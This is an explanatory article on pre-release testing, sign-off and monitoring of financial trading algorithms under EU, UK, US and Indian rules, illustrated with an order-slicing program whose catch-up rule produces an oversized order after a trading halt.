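# Testing and approving trading algorithms before release, in place of approving each trade

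## What took the place of approving each order?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments with computer programs that set at least one feature of each order, such as its price, size or timing. Most professional trading now works this way. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, described professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Firms that trade by algorithm don't usually have a person approve each order. Instead, they test the program, have a named person authorise its release, limit what it may do, monitor it while it runs and review it again when they change it.

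### Orders, slices and releases

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an instrument, usually at a stated price. A trader or a program sends it to a venue, which is an exchange or another market where buyers' and sellers' orders meet. The venue matches it with an order on the opposite side, or holds it until someone trades against it or the sender cancels it.

A pension fund might decide to sell 100,000 shares in one company. If its broker sent the whole amount as a single order, other traders would see far more shares on offer than usual, and buyers would lower their bids before the fund had sold much. So the broker splits the fund's instruction, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. The simplest rule is to sell equal amounts at equal intervals. At one 200-share order a minute, the sale would take 500 child orders over eight hours and twenty minutes,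 nearly a full trading day in London.

Commercial software routinely splits large orders into smaller ones. In the method described in *TT Order Types*, a manual from the trading software firm Trading Technologies, the user enters an interval and a slice size, and the program divides the parent quantity by the slice size to find how many child orders to send. The firm also sells a more flexible version. According to *TT Time Weighted Average Price*, this version is meant to keep the sale price close to the market's average without alerting others to the size of the order, and the user can also choose a duration, a trading style and price triggers.

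A program of this kind is a trading algorithm. A release is one version of it in live use, including its code, its settings and the markets where it may trade. The settings matter as much as the code. If the interval were set to one second instead of one minute, the same slicing program would try to sell the fund's entire holding in eight minutes and twenty seconds.

One clerk could approve a slice a minute, but a broker working a thousand such parent orders would need a thousand approvals a minute, and many programs react to a price in less time than a person takes to read it. The volume in the United States gives a sense of the scale: the consolidated audit trail, a database through which regulators follow orders across the American markets, took in 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022, according to its operator's figures in the Federal Register (2026). (An event is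 a step in the life of an order, such as its arrival or cancellation, so the number of orders is smaller.)

### Approving an action and approving a rule

A person who approves an order approves one known action. For example, if the order is to sell 200 shares of a company on a particular exchange now, at £5 or better, the approver can see every term on the screen and compare the price with the latest one. The whole order is worth about £1,000.

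A person who approves a program approves a rule for producing actions that nobody yet knows. One can write the rule as a function:

order = f(market data, parent order, settings, what the program has done so far)

At sign-off, the approver can read the algorithm and see what it returned for the inputs the testers tried, but the inputs it will receive in live trading do not exist yet. The approver therefore has to judge how the algorithm will behave on every input it may receive from the results on a sample of them.

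The developers might add a sensible-looking rule to the slicing program: if a slice fails to sell within its minute, add the unsold shares to the next slice. On an ordinary day, the program would then send orders of 200 shares and occasionally 400. But if the exchange halted trading in the company for two hours, the backlog would grow by 200 shares a minute. When trading reopened, the program would send a single order for about 24,000 shares, nearly a quarter of the holding, just when the price was least settled. Few traders would have approved that order if they had seen it on a screen, even though someone had approved the line of code that produced it.

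Approving orders one at a time also has a weakness, because the clerk who stops the 24,000-share order learns nothing about the rule behind it. The same program may be about to do the same thing for forty other clients. A reviewer of the program can ask what it does after a halt and have the developers correct the rule once for every client.

In this example a person still decided to sell, and a program only executed the sale. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, makes the same distinction between investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, and order execution algorithms, which generate and send the orders once a person or program has made that decision. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, observed in *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) that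 some firms combine both in a single strategy. At such a firm there may be no parent order that a person approved, so the firm has to rely entirely on its sign-off of the program.

### The life of one release

The slicing program starts as a proposal from a trading desk. At the better-run firms in the FCA's 2018 review, a project lead ran the work throughout, and staff considered at the outset how the program might harm the market and what limits it would need. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority or PRA (2018), expects every algorithm to have named owners who answer for its use and performance. This stage produces a specification that sets out the program's purpose, its designers' assumptions and the data it uses. A thin specification causes trouble later because reviewers can only judge the program's behaviour against a statement of what it should do. The slicing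 program's specification ought to state what happens to unsold shares.

Developers then write the code. For each material change to the software, RTS 6 requires the firm to record when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what it changed.

Next, people who did not write the code examine it. The PRA expects a competent team that took no part in the development to carry out the testing, and the FCA counted having a separate team check code as good practice. A reviewer who reads the catch-up line may ask how large the backlog can grow. If the developers answer by capping every child order at 600 shares, the question, the answer and the new line belong in the file.

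The program is then tested on data. In a backtest, the testers calculate how it would have done on past market data. In a simulation, they run it against an artificial market that accepts its orders and can stage events such as a two-hour trading halt. The same code can pass one test and fail the other. A year of past prices may contain no halt in this company's shares, so the uncapped rule could pass a backtest, while a staged halt would expose its flaw at once. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade on their own account. Some simulated theoretical scenarios, some used historical periods of market stress, and some did both. At some firms, the regulator found the simulations unsophisticated or too narrow in the conditions they tried. The testers decide whether the program has passed. Their results are kept on file, and the PRA expects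 the file to list material differences between the test system and the live one.

The conformance test comes next and checks that the program exchanges messages correctly with the venue's systems. The venue sets the requirements and the firm keeps the result, though the FCA found in 2025 that poorly defined procedures at some firms had led to poor records. A pass is evidence only about communication. A program with the uncapped rule could also pass, because an order for 24,000 shares is a well-formed message.

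Now a named person decides whether the release may trade. Under RTS 6, senior management must designate this person. The PRA also expects the trading desk, risk management and the other control functions each to sign off on the risks that concern them, in both normal and severe but plausible conditions. The evidence available to the decision-maker varies a good deal. In 2018 the FCA praised firms where an independent committee, with members from risk, compliance, legal, technology and other departments, reviewed the documents and checked the algorithm against its original specification. It criticised others where a handful of people signed at the end, with no independent member and too little evidence.

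The sign-off record defines what the firm has approved. The PRA expects each firm to keep an inventory that lists each algorithm's owner, approval date, any restrictions, and the regions, asset classes, instruments, desks and portfolios the approval covers. The PRA treats a regional variation as a new algorithm that needs its own tests and approval, so a sign-off for British shares does not extend to Japanese ones. The scope of a sign-off also depends on what the firm counts as one algorithm. ESMA has warned that firms may group many instruments and venues as one strategy, or claim to run thousands of strategies, and either practice makes it hard to tell what was tested.

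The program then starts with small trades. On its first day it might sell 2,000 of the fund's shares in one company, on one exchange, over ten minutes and under tight limits. These trades provide the first evidence from a market in which other traders can react to the program's orders. The ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review released their algorithms in slow phases, and the regulator highlighted the use of small pilot trades, which staff examined closely. At the firms with the strongest procedures, senior staff approved each stage and the approvals were recorded. Other firms had no formal written procedure and no one clearly responsible for parts of the process.

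Once the limits reach their normal level, the program sends orders without human approval, though automatic checks can still block them. The trader in charge and a separate risk function watch the trading as it happens, and they can cancel the program's open orders and shut it down. The firm keeps a log of orders, from which it must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each one.

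Some months later, the desk wants to halve the interval or add a second exchange. ESMA treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance as a material change. Someone designated by senior management must review a material change, the program must then be tested again, and the firm adds an entry to its change record.

Retiring an algorithm gets less attention than any other step. The approval procedures that RTS 6 requires cover development, deployment and later updates, but not retirement. The PRA expects a firm to have a written process for decommissioning an algorithm and to record the retirement date in its inventory. That record is of limited use if the old code stays on the live servers, where a wrong setting could start it again.

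Few firms have kept all of these records well. In its 2018 review, the FCA reported that it had seen many poorly documented processes and decisions, and that the firms concerned had difficulty showing that their approvals were robust. By 2025 it found formal, documented deployment procedures at most of the ten specialist firms it sampled, which is progress, though the sample was small.

### When trading is algorithmic in law

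A firm owes these duties only if its trading meets the legal definition of algorithmic trading. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines this as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. The parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to venues, confirm them or process completed trades. The UK regulator, the FCA, keeps the definition in the *algorithmic trading* entry of its rulebook, the Handbook.

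Slicing an order counts as algorithmic trading under ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), an official answer to a question about the definition. The test is whether the system changes the order, for example by splitting it or redirecting the unsold part to another venue. A router that picks an exchange and passes the order on unmodified is exempt. The fund's sale therefore counts, although a person decided to sell and chose the amount. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided that no algorithm handles the execution. Firms that the FCA held up as examples in 2018 put such programs under the same controls anyway.

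In February 2026 ESMA rejected the argument that the rules on algorithmic trading do not apply when a trader has to authorise every order. A firm could have argued this because the definition refers to "limited or no human intervention", and authorising every order might count as more than limited. ESMA noted that many firms do have a trader authorise single or multiple orders before submission, but said that an algorithm has still determined some of the orders' parameters. On its reading, the definition excludes only trading in which people determine every parameter.

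The briefing is not binding, and a court could disagree with it, but ESMA's position has firmer support in legislation. Article 18 of a separate EU regulation, reproduced in its UK version in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats a system as having no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions according to pre-determined parameters at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. A system can therefore meet this definition even if a trader authorises its orders at another stage.

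If a clerk had to approve each of the fund's 500 child orders, the broker's legal position would stay the same, because the program would still choose the size and minute of each sale. The broker would still have to test the program, have someone authorise its release and set its limits. It would fall outside these rules only if a person chose the size, price and moment of all 500 sales.

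## What must a firm do before an algorithm goes live in Europe?

Article 17 of MiFID II applies to the broker that sells the fund's shares with a slicing program. In the FCA's summary, a firm must keep its trading systems resilient and within set limits, prevent incorrect orders that could disrupt the market, and test and monitor the systems properly. RTS 6 sets out these duties in more detail. MiFID II is a directive, which each member state writes into its own law, while RTS 6 is a regulation and binds firms directly. The UK kept both sets of duties when it left the EU.

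ESMA notes that Article 17 also covers exchange members that are exempt from authorisation as investment firms, including insurers and pension funds. If the fund joined an exchange and ran its own slicing program there, it would have the same duties as the broker.

### Governance and compliance staff

Article 1 of RTS 6 requires a firm to set out formally who is accountable for its algorithms and how it approves their development, release and updates. Staff must be able to obtain instructions and act on them quickly when a problem appears. The firm must also separate its trading desks from supporting functions such as risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2016), the text of RTS 6 that the European Commission adopted before it had a number, gives a further reason in its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs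 before the articles). A firm should depend less on any one person or unit. The arrangements must suit the nature, scale and complexity of the business, so a firm of fifteen people does not need the same committees as a bank.

Article 2 requires compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They don't have to read the code, but they must be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. They must also be able to reach the people who control the kill switch at all times, or have access to it themselves.

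Article 3 also requires that risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the people running an algorithm when its trading causes disorder or raises suspicion of market abuse. Both conditions arise only once trading is under way. RTS 6 gives compliance staff no veto over a release, so a firm that wants them to have one must include it in its own procedures.

### Bought-in algorithms

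Under Article 4, a small broker that buys its slicing program from a software company remains fully responsible for its duties, and it must have enough knowledge and documentation of the program to meet them. If the seller is based outside the EU and is not authorised there as an investment firm, ESMA considers the EU broker solely responsible.

In ESMA's view, a broker's contract with the seller of a trading program should let the broker review the program's data, test documents and records, and suspend the program without the seller's consent. ESMA accepts that a broker may lack direct control over a program it buys and so be unable to meet every technical requirement itself. In that case, the seller can promise in the contract that the program complies. The broker then relies on that promise instead of its own test, but it still answers to its supervisor if the promise proves false.

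The FCA's 2025 review suggests that this reliance is common among firms that buy algorithms. Those in its sample depended on their vendors' simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendors had developed programs for which the firms were legally responsible.

### Testing and authorisation

Before a firm releases an algorithm or makes a substantial update, Article 5(1) requires it to establish clearly delineated methods for development and testing. The methods must cover design, performance, record-keeping and approval, and they must allocate responsibilities and resources. They must also ensure that the algorithm meets four aims, which Article 5(4) sets out:

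- It does not behave in an unintended manner.
- It complies with the firm's obligations under RTS 6.
- It complies with the rules and systems of the venues it uses.
- It does not contribute to disorderly trading, it keeps working effectively in stressed markets, and the firm can switch it off there if necessary.

Whether an algorithm meets the first aim depends on what the firm intended. After a trading halt, the slicing program sent an order for 24,000 shares. If the specification requires only that unsold shares carry over, the developers could argue that the program did what they intended. If it caps each order at 600 shares, the order was plainly unintended. A vague specification therefore sets a vague standard for the firm and gives a supervisor less basis for finding a breach.

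The fourth aim does not depend on the firm's intentions. An order for 24,000 shares just after a halt could contribute to disorder whether or not anyone had planned it. The firm must also adapt its tests to the markets where the algorithm will run, so results from heavily traded shares would only weakly support releasing it in rarely traded ones.

Article 7 requires the firm to test for the first, second and fourth aims in an environment separate from its production environment. The production environment is everything used in live trading, including the traders' hardware and software, the links to venues, the market data and the risk controls. Separation reduces the risk that a test order reaches a real exchange. Article 7 does not cover the third aim, which the firm checks at least partly in conformance tests with the venue's own systems. The firm may use its own test environment or one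 provided by a venue or vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

Article 7 does not require the test environment to resemble the live one. A firm could keep the two properly separate and still learn little from its tests, for example because its test system processes prices more slowly than its live system. The PRA expects firms to document material differences between the two, which partly addresses this problem because reviewers can then judge how much each difference weakens the results.

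Under Article 5(2), a person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. The article does not require that person to have any particular seniority, independence or technical skill, and it does not specify what evidence they must see. It allows a firm to designate the head of the desk that asked for the algorithm, though the separation of duties in Article 1 might make that choice hard to defend. The firm must also set launch limits before the algorithm starts trading.

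### Algorithms that Article 5(6) exempts

Under Article 5(6), the authorisation, the required content of the methods, the four aims and the duty to test again apply only to "trading algorithms leading to order execution". On its own, the phrase is loose, since most trading algorithms eventually lead to an executed order. A recital limits the exemption to pure investment decision algorithms whose orders people execute by non-automated means.

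Suppose the fund's manager has a program that ranks shares each morning and produces a list of orders, such as selling 100,000 shares of one company and buying 40,000 of another. If a dealer arranges each trade by telephone, the exemption covers the ranking program. If the dealer instead passes the list to the slicing program, the exemption does not apply, and someone must authorise both programs.

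The fund would still need a method for developing and testing the exempt program, records of material changes, launch limits and a yearly review. If introducing the program materially changed the production environment, a designated person would have to review that change first. But nobody would have to authorise the program itself, and the fund's methods would not have to ensure any of the four aims.

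The recital ties the testing requirements to an algorithm's potential effect on fair and orderly markets. This explains the exemption, since a dealer on the telephone is unlikely to flood an exchange with orders. The exemption is harder to justify if the aim is to protect the fund's own investors, because a mistake in the ranking program could lead the dealer to sell the wrong shares without disrupting the market. The dealer handles each order but may be unable to tell whether the ranking behind it is sound, and in this case the law doesn't require anyone to approve the ranking program.

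### Duties to reach a result and duties to follow a procedure

RTS 6 requires firms both to achieve certain results and to follow certain procedures. This matters after an accident, when a firm may have followed every procedure and still have failed to achieve a required result.

| Provision | Kind of duty | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: separate desks from control functions so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading | Procedure with a stated result | A trader concealed unauthorised trades |
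| Article 2: ensure that compliance staff understand the algorithms in general | Result | Compliance staff can't explain what an algorithm does |
| Article 5(1): establish methods for development and testing | Procedure | The firm released an algorithm before it had a method |
| Article 5(2): have a designated person authorise the release | Procedure | Nobody authorised it, or the wrong person did |
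| Article 5(4): use methods that ensure the four aims | Result, on a strict reading | The algorithm behaved in an unintended manner |
| Article 7: test in a separate environment | Procedure | The firm ran the tests on its live systems |
| Article 9: issue a yearly report and remedy the deficiencies it identifies | Procedure, then result | There is no report, or the firm left a known fault in place |

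Article 5(4) is the hardest to classify. The methods must "ensure" that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, and on a strict reading any malfunction would mean the methods had failed. No test on a sample of inputs can guarantee that an algorithm will never malfunction. On a more lenient reading, the methods need only be good enough to prevent malfunctions that a careful firm could have foreseen. ESMA accepts that the scope and intensity of testing may vary with the nature, scale and complexity of the business, which fits the lenient reading better but does not settle the question. The duty to authorise a release is much easier to satisfy, because the right person's signature is enough, even if their judgement was poor.

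### The yearly self-assessment and validation report

Article 9 requires a firm to assess its own compliance and issue a validation report each year. The report covers the firm's algorithms, its governance and approval arrangements, its plans for keeping the business running after a failure, and its overall compliance with Article 17. The assessment includes stress tests of the systems' capacity.

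The risk management function drafts the report with help from staff with the necessary technical knowledge, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. Internal auditors then audit the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must remedy the deficiencies. A firm without an internal audit function can skip the audit, and one without a risk management function can give the drafting to another function. At a very small firm, the people who assess the algorithms may therefore work closely with those who built them. In 2018 the FCA found that smaller firms often combined the risk function with other roles and struggled to show that it was independent.

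ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and say whether they consider themselves compliant with each relevant one. An annex to RTS 6 lists factors for judging the nature, scale and complexity of a business. ESMA treats these as points to consider, not standards to meet. The AFM, the Dutch markets supervisor, has a form for this self-assessment that reproduces each article. For each one, the firm rates itself good, pass, insufficient or not applicable, states whether it applied the article in proportion to its size and whether it needs to correct anything, and gives its reasons.

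Such a form makes omissions easy to spot, but the firm still grades itself. A supervisor who reads "good" beside Article 5 learns something only if the firm's reasons cite evidence, such as test results for particular algorithms. The yearly cycle is also too slow to check each release, because an algorithm that goes live just after one report may trade for nearly a year before the next report covers it.

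### Named senior managers in the UK

In February 2026, the UK text of Articles 5 to 8 had the same wording as the European Commission's. The main difference is what British supervisors add to it. For banks, the most detailed addition is the PRA's supervisory statement SS5/18, which has been in effect since 30 June 2018 and sets out expectations rather than rules.

The PRA expects a bank's governing body, or its risk committee, to approve the framework for overseeing algorithmic trading. The management body should itself understand the bank's algorithmic trading and its most important risk controls. It should identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and record that duty in the manager's statement of responsibilities.

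SS5/18 also goes further than RTS 6 before a release. The PRA expects separate sign-offs from control functions, whereas Article 5(2) of RTS 6 requires authorisation from only one designated person. Risk managers should have the authority to restrict algorithmic trading as well as to challenge it. The PRA expects banks to test all algorithms before deployment, with no exemption like the one in Article 5(6). SS5/18 also covers instruments traded outside regulated markets, such as spot foreign exchange.

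Under UK law, the people who approve the release or material amendment of an algorithm, or who monitor it, hold a "certification function", which means the firm itself must certify that they are fit for the role. After an accident at a bank, regulators can therefore question named people: the algorithm's owner about how it was meant to behave, the person who authorised the release about the evidence for it, and the senior manager about the system of approval.

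The senior manager a firm names may not understand its trading. In 2018 the FCA found that senior managers were often well informed, but some at firms that did not specialise in algorithmic trading knew too little about it.

### The FCA's findings on governance

The FCA's 2025 review is good evidence of how firms carry out these duties. It covered ten firms of different sizes, which the FCA calls principal trading firms. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to check whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good the self-assessment was and what evidence supported its conclusions. It then requested data and looked more closely at particular areas, partly through meetings with the firms.

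This design works for studying governance but is less suited to showing whether the algorithms were safe, because the FCA relied mainly on the firms' own accounts and did not report testing any algorithms itself. The sample of ten specialist firms also provides little evidence about banks or fund managers.

The FCA concluded that self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that most firms understood the requirements better. The larger firms generally had the most comprehensive assessments. Some firms had external auditors review theirs. The auditors often made recommendations, and the firms tracked their completion. At other firms, the FCA found out-of-date policies, unclear processes and deficiencies that had been slow to be addressed. Some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. These omissions are serious because a self-assessment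 is meant to find gaps, and a reader who looked only at a firm's overall conclusion would miss them.

The 2018 work covered a wider range of firms, including investment banks and investment managers, and drew on interviews with traders, researchers and software developers. Because the samples differ, it is impossible to say how much any particular kind of firm improved. Some improvement was to be expected, since the examples in the 2018 work came from before MiFID II took effect in January 2018, when firms did not yet owe the yearly report under RTS 6. By 2025 they had been producing such reports for seven years.

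Both reviews found weaknesses in the knowledge of compliance staff. In 2018, compliance staff at most of the smaller specialist firms took part throughout development but did not necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. At larger, more complex firms, they were not always fully involved. In 2025, some firms had compliance staff with very strong technical knowledge who challenged developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At other firms, limited knowledge restricted their ability to challenge trading, and some relied more on the risk function. Article 2 may contribute to this, because a person can have a "general understanding" of an algorithm without knowing enough to find its faults.

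The review also found that most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not identify the people who could operate each one. Some boards received no management information on deployments. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and, where it thought this appropriate, used attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it has acted. The review created no new requirements.

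### The status of ESMA's briefing and changes to RTS 6

ESMA's February 2026 briefing interprets RTS 6 but does not amend it. ESMA issued it under a power to develop practical tools for national supervisors. Unlike ESMA's formal guidelines, the briefing is not subject to "comply or explain", which requires national authorities to state whether they will follow the guidelines and give reasons if they will not. In its announcement, ESMA (2026) said it might update the briefing.

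The briefing is still likely to affect firms, because ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it when they authorise firms, carry out inspections and train staff. A firm that departs from it does not break the law by doing so, but may have to explain its choice to an inspector. Duties that the briefing repeats from RTS 6, such as the yearly report, are binding under RTS 6. British supervisors are not obliged to use the briefing.

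The UK has changed RTS 6 only slightly since the FCA's August 2025 review. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation) (Organisational Requirements) Instrument 2025* (2025) amended two paragraphs of Article 9, mainly to replace references to a regulation that the UK was revoking. The PRA made a parallel amendment, and both took effect on 23 October 2025. The FCA explained in *Handbook Notice 134* that it was keeping the substance of the revoked regulation's requirements, without changing policy or scope. The risk management function still drafts the validation report.

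The July 2024 version of the official UK text of the European Commission's regulation lists the whole of RTS 6 for revocation under a 2023 statute, though the revocation had not yet taken effect. Under that statute, UK regulators are replacing financial law inherited from the EU with their own rules, so the duties may remain after revocation. The FCA has already proposed moving parts of RTS 7, which governs trading venues, into its Handbook and revoking RTS 8, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. RTS 6 is not among the standards that article lists.

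The European Commission proposed changes to MiFID II in December 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025) reports that the rules on authorising and operating trading venues would move from the directive into MiFIR, a directly binding regulation. Those rules concern venues, while Article 17 and RTS 6 set the duties of the firms that trade on them. The proposal was not yet law in early March 2026, when a Council working party was due to discuss its trading provisions, according to the Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026).

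## Does anyone outside the firm approve the algorithm?

Under RTS 6, the firm authorises each release, and no regulator has to approve it. No American authority approves trading algorithms either. American rules instead put duties on the broker that sends the orders to market and on the people who design the programs. India goes further, because its exchanges register individual algorithms for retail investors and give each one an identifier. China requires traders to report their automated trading before they start, but this reporting does not amount to approval.

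### The broker's controls in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American markets in shares and other securities. Its Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, applies when orders leave a broker for an exchange. Before the SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this naked access if nothing checked the orders on the way. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them.

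*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed the fault for two minutes, the program would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls that automatically reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an out-of-bounds price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so a hedge fund that trades through the broker can't loosen them.

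The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of SEC staff, says the checks apply to orders typed by a trader as well as those generated by a computer. The exception is an order that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person.

Which orders the checks block depends on the limits. A size limit of 10,000 shares would block the 24,000-share order that the slicing program sent after the trading halt, but a limit of 30,000 would let it through. The rule requires "appropriate" limits but gives no figures. For credit and capital limits, the SEC's staff expect a broker to use reasonable business judgement and be able to justify the amount it chooses.

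Each year, the broker must review how well its controls work. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificate and the rule does not require it to send the SEC a copy, so outsiders see it mainly when they inspect the firm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokers. Its *Market Access Rule* lists questions for firms to consider, including how they use tests of their controls to support the certificate. The certificate covers the controls and not the algorithms behind the orders, so a chief executive could truthfully sign it without knowing that the slicing program existed.

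The SEC's 2010 estimates add up to about $82,000 a year for each broker, excluding the cost of setting up the system. About a quarter of that was the chief executive's time, which the SEC put at five hours a year and $4,055 an hour, based on pay at large banks. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, the SEC later estimated that 500 brokers would each need 160 hours of staff time and $20,500 of outside spending, a total of about $92,000 per broker.

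The main advantage of the SEC's market access rule is that its checks can stop a bad order whether the cause is a coding fault or a typing error, and nobody outside the firm has to understand the program. Its weakness is that a faulty program can still do harm through orders that each fall within the limits. The SEC can punish a broker whose controls were inadequate, but by then the orders have already reached the market. WilmerHale's *Recent Regulatory Developments Regarding Market Access Rule* discusses the first such case, the SEC's 2013 settlement with the broker Knight Capital.

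### Guidance on development and an exam for developers

FINRA's *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015), also known as Regulatory Notice 15-09, suggests practices for firms to consider when they design and test a program. Many of them, including independent testing, a separate test system and approval of material changes, resemble European rules and supervisors' expectations. The notice also suggests a pilot phase of limited size where feasible.

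FINRA based these practices largely on problems its staff had found in examinations and investigations. Firms must have appropriate policies for reviewing and testing their algorithms, but the individual practices in the notice are only suggestions. FINRA also warned that a firm could adopt them and still fail to meet its legal duties.

The notice suggests that each firm keep a basic written summary of what its algorithms are meant to do, so that compliance staff and regulators don't have to start with the code. The summary takes little work to write, but one that left out the slicing program's rule about unsold shares would not reveal the program's fault.

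FINRA does require some of the people behind an algorithm to qualify. Since 30 January 2017, anyone at a broker who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy, or who supervises that work day to day, has had to pass the Series 57 exam and register as a securities trader. The rule covers strategies for shares, preferred shares and convertible debt. *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*, FINRA's Regulatory Notice 16-21, describes the change.

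The rule covers a program that splits large orders but not one that only suggests trades. At the broker that built the slicing program, the head trader who designed the strategy and the lead developer who directed the coding would need to register. The junior developer who wrote the line about unsold shares probably would not. If the broker had bought the program ready-made, nobody there would have to register for designing it, but the person who monitored its performance would.

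FINRA generally defines a significant modification as a code change that affects the strategy's logic. Capping each child order at 600 shares would probably count. Switching market data suppliers generally would not, although the program might behave differently if the new data arrived late or contained errors.

Firms must pay for the exam and registration, and must assign each registered developer to a suitably registered supervisor, who may be outside the developer's usual reporting line. FINRA wants every firm to have at least one person who understands both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the result complies with the rules. The exam is a modest test of that, and FINRA describes the aim as a basic familiarity with the firm's regulatory obligations. FINRA does not examine the release, and a developer who has passed the exam could still write the uncapped rule.

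### Regulation AT and the dispute over source code

Rule 15c3-5 does not cover futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC, regulates those markets. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required the trading firm, its futures broker and the exchange to each run checks on orders. Some trading firms that held no customers' money would also have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

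The most disputed part of the proposal would have required trading firms to keep their source code, the text of a program as its developers write it, and hand it over when CFTC staff asked. The law firm Cadwalader (2016) explained that staff would not have needed the commissioners' approval to ask. Firms would still not have needed the CFTC's permission to release an algorithm.

The CFTC received 54 comment letters, and another 19 after a public discussion in June 2016. That November it issued a revision, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which reduced the three levels of control to two. The revision also based registration partly on how much a firm traded, according to FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade body. To obtain source code, staff would need a subpoena or a "special call", an official demand for records, and the commissioners would have to vote on either one.

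The commissioners voted two to one to publish the revision. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, Giancarlo (2016) pointed out that the CFTC could already subpoena source code. The owner of the code can contest a subpoena's scope, timing and manner, but could not have contested those of a special call. He argued that the special call would not be faster either, since both needed a vote. He also feared leaks, and noted that hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency. If the CFTC was serious about confidentiality, he wrote, it could promise to read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection.

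The industry largely agreed with Giancarlo. In Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns* (2016), FIA supported stronger risk controls but called the proposed access to code unacceptable. FIA's members had an interest in the outcome because they owned much of the code, but Giancarlo's point about speed is still sound. The CFTC argued that algorithmic trading was growing and that it needed to determine whether algorithms were disrupting the markets. Code could help with that after a disruption, but it would be much harder to use as a routine check because officials would need to understand many firms' programs, settings and data.

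Giancarlo's objections to the rest of the proposal were about who could do the checking. Firms that bought trading software would have had to hand over code that they did not control and that their suppliers had said they would not release. Exchanges would have had to find and correct poor settings in trading firms' controls, although they had told the CFTC they lacked the technical ability to judge those settings. FIA estimated that the whole scheme could take several years to put in place.

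The CFTC withdrew its proposed Regulation AT in June 2020 by three votes to two. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (CFTC, 2020) rejected the new registration duties, CFTC access to code without a subpoena, and detailed rules on risk controls. The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, said that a list of controls written in 2015 would have become outdated as markets changed.

Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* reports that when the CFTC withdrew Reg AT, it proposed the Electronic Trading Risk Principles in its place. These apply to exchanges. Under the proposal, an exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions linked to electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The exchange may choose any reasonable methods, which could include requiring traders to test their systems.

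Exchanges know their own systems better than the CFTC does, which is the best argument for leaving the methods to them. The principles also cost trading firms far less than Regulation AT would have. But they may have changed little in practice. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who supported them, said they merely codified what exchanges already did. Under the principles, the CFTC learns about a significant disruption after it happens and still needs a subpoena to read the code that caused it.

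### India's registered algorithms

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) gave exchanges a direct role in approving algorithms for retail investors, who trade their own money through a broker, in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular of 4 February. These investors' software connects to the broker through an API, an interface that lets one program send instructions to another.

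Exchanges supervise the testing of these algorithms and decide which providers may offer them, according to RegAlert (2025) and TaxGuru (2025), which both reproduce the circular. Brokers are responsible for API security and for handling investors' complaints. Tax Management India's *New SEBI Framework Requires Exchange Registration and Two-Factor Authentication* (2025) explains that every order an algorithm sends through an API must carry an exchange-issued identifier. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them with an exchange only if their orders exceed a set threshold.

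The identifier lets an exchange connect orders from different people to the same program. If forty investors used the uncapped slicing program, the exchange would receive forty unusually large orders after a trading halt. Identifiers would let it trace the orders to one algorithm and contact the provider or the brokers, without first having to work out whether the orders were related.

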